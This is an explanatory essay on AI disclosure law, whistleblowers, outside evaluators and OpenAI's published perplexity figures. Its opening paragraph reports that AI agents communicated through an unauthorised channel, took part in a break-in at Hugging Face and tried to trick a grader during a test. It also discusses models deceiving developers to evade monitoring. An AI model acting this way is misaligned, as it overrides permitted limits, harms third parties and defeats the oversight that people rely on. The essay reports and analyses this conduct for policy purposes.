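The Hugging Face break-in shows that a company's duty to disclose an incident can depend on how the law defines it. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the break-in. SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside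 a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents had tried to trick a grader during a hacking test. OpenAI disclosed the episode, but a company that wanted to hide it could have argued that the law did not apply.

### Whistleblowers and government evaluators

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Other staff can rely on the state's general whistleblower law if they report a violation, but they have less protection if the danger they notice breaks no law. SB 53 doesn't protect anyone who posts doubts online, which Kokotajlo wants employees to be free to do. A large developer must also let its risk staff report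 dangers anonymously within the company, and must tell them each month what it is doing about their reports.

New York's amendment has no section on whistleblowers. Illinois protects employees who raise safety concerns and requires confidential channels for them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

None of the three state laws puts government staff inside a company. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators there, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They could examine a model without waiting for the company to release it or for an employee to complain. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

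### Pachocki's figures

Companies have sometimes disclosed more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the essay Pachocki published in November 2026, gives internal measurements for the company's models since GPT-3.5. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets. Pachocki admitted that the figures would show competitors more about OpenAI's progress, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

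The figures are for *log-perplexity*, another name for the pretraining loss described earlier. A model reads a text it has not seen in training and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*)

A lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, so it typically gave the right token a probability of 37 per cent. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or 40 per cent. The model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47 per cent.

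Outsiders learned something important from these small differences. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a score of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. At the recent rate, a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months.

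Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring their models. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. He acknowledged that perplexity doesn't register gains from reasoning, like o1's, so a company could stay within a limit based on perplexity alone while its models became much more capable.

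Comparing companies would also be difficult. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores depend on the data and on how a model divides text into tokens. He also reports Toby Ord's worry that the sudden acceleration might be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because OpenAI used its own private code for the measurements.

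### Safety findings that also help capability

Bostrom approved of sharing safety techniques that give away little else, but some of the most useful ones give away more. For example, safety researchers helped develop training from human feedback to make AI do what people want. It also made chatbots much more useful, which helped companies sell them.

Sometimes a company can answer a safety question without helping its rivals. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR asked four companies whether any of their models could reason internally in a form other than human language, which would make the reasoning much harder to monitor. All four said no. That answer is very important for safety, but a competitor could learn very little from it about how to build a model.

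METR could ask only questions with an obvious connection to the dangers it had already thought of. One of its evaluators explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that METR couldn't ask a company to describe its whole training process in detail. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors. Narrow questions protect trade secrets, but they are unlikely to reveal a problem that nobody has imagined. The researchers who could find such a problem would need to see the methods that companies most want to hide.

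### Leaks from vetted researchers

Giving 10,000 people access makes leaks almost certain. If each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking something in a year, there will be about ten leaks a year on average, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000. With 20 researchers, the chance of no leaks is 98 per cent.

A company should therefore share with the larger group only what it could accept being made public. Kokotajlo's proposal mostly meets this test, because the researchers would use the models without receiving the weights or code. A leaked conversation with a model usually does little damage. The company could also limit each person's use, which would make it harder for rivals to collect answers for training their own models.

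Information about training methods would have to go to a much smaller group, and METR's evaluator describes the drawbacks. In one exercise, a METR employee worked alone inside a company for three weeks and couldn't tell even his manager how it was going. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the information behind the report on losing control. When they could finally talk to more of their peers, those peers raised many considerations the group had missed.

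### Claims no outsider can check

A published score is useful only if people can trust it. A company that had to list its best internal results could leave out its newest model, or test it without trying hard to bring out its abilities. The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. In California, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. New York cut its planned maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

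Evaluators inside the company could check claims more thoroughly, but the company or the government could restrict their access. Employees might also report a lie, though doing so would put their careers at risk.

Kokotajlo now favours a more radical solution as part of Plan A, his group's proposed agreement between the United States and China. The largest training centres would publish their training methods, architectures and safety techniques, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. METR's evaluator explains that outsiders could see almost everything a company's researchers saw and run the same experiments, though nobody would get direct access to the weights. Outsiders could then easily check a company's claims, and researchers at rival companies would have the expertise and motive to do so.

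The evaluator admits that this would destroy enormously valuable trade secrets and erase much of the United States' lead over China, so a more limited system of outside audits is more likely. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* warned that if companies published every new technique, somebody might use one to make an existing open-weight model dangerously capable.
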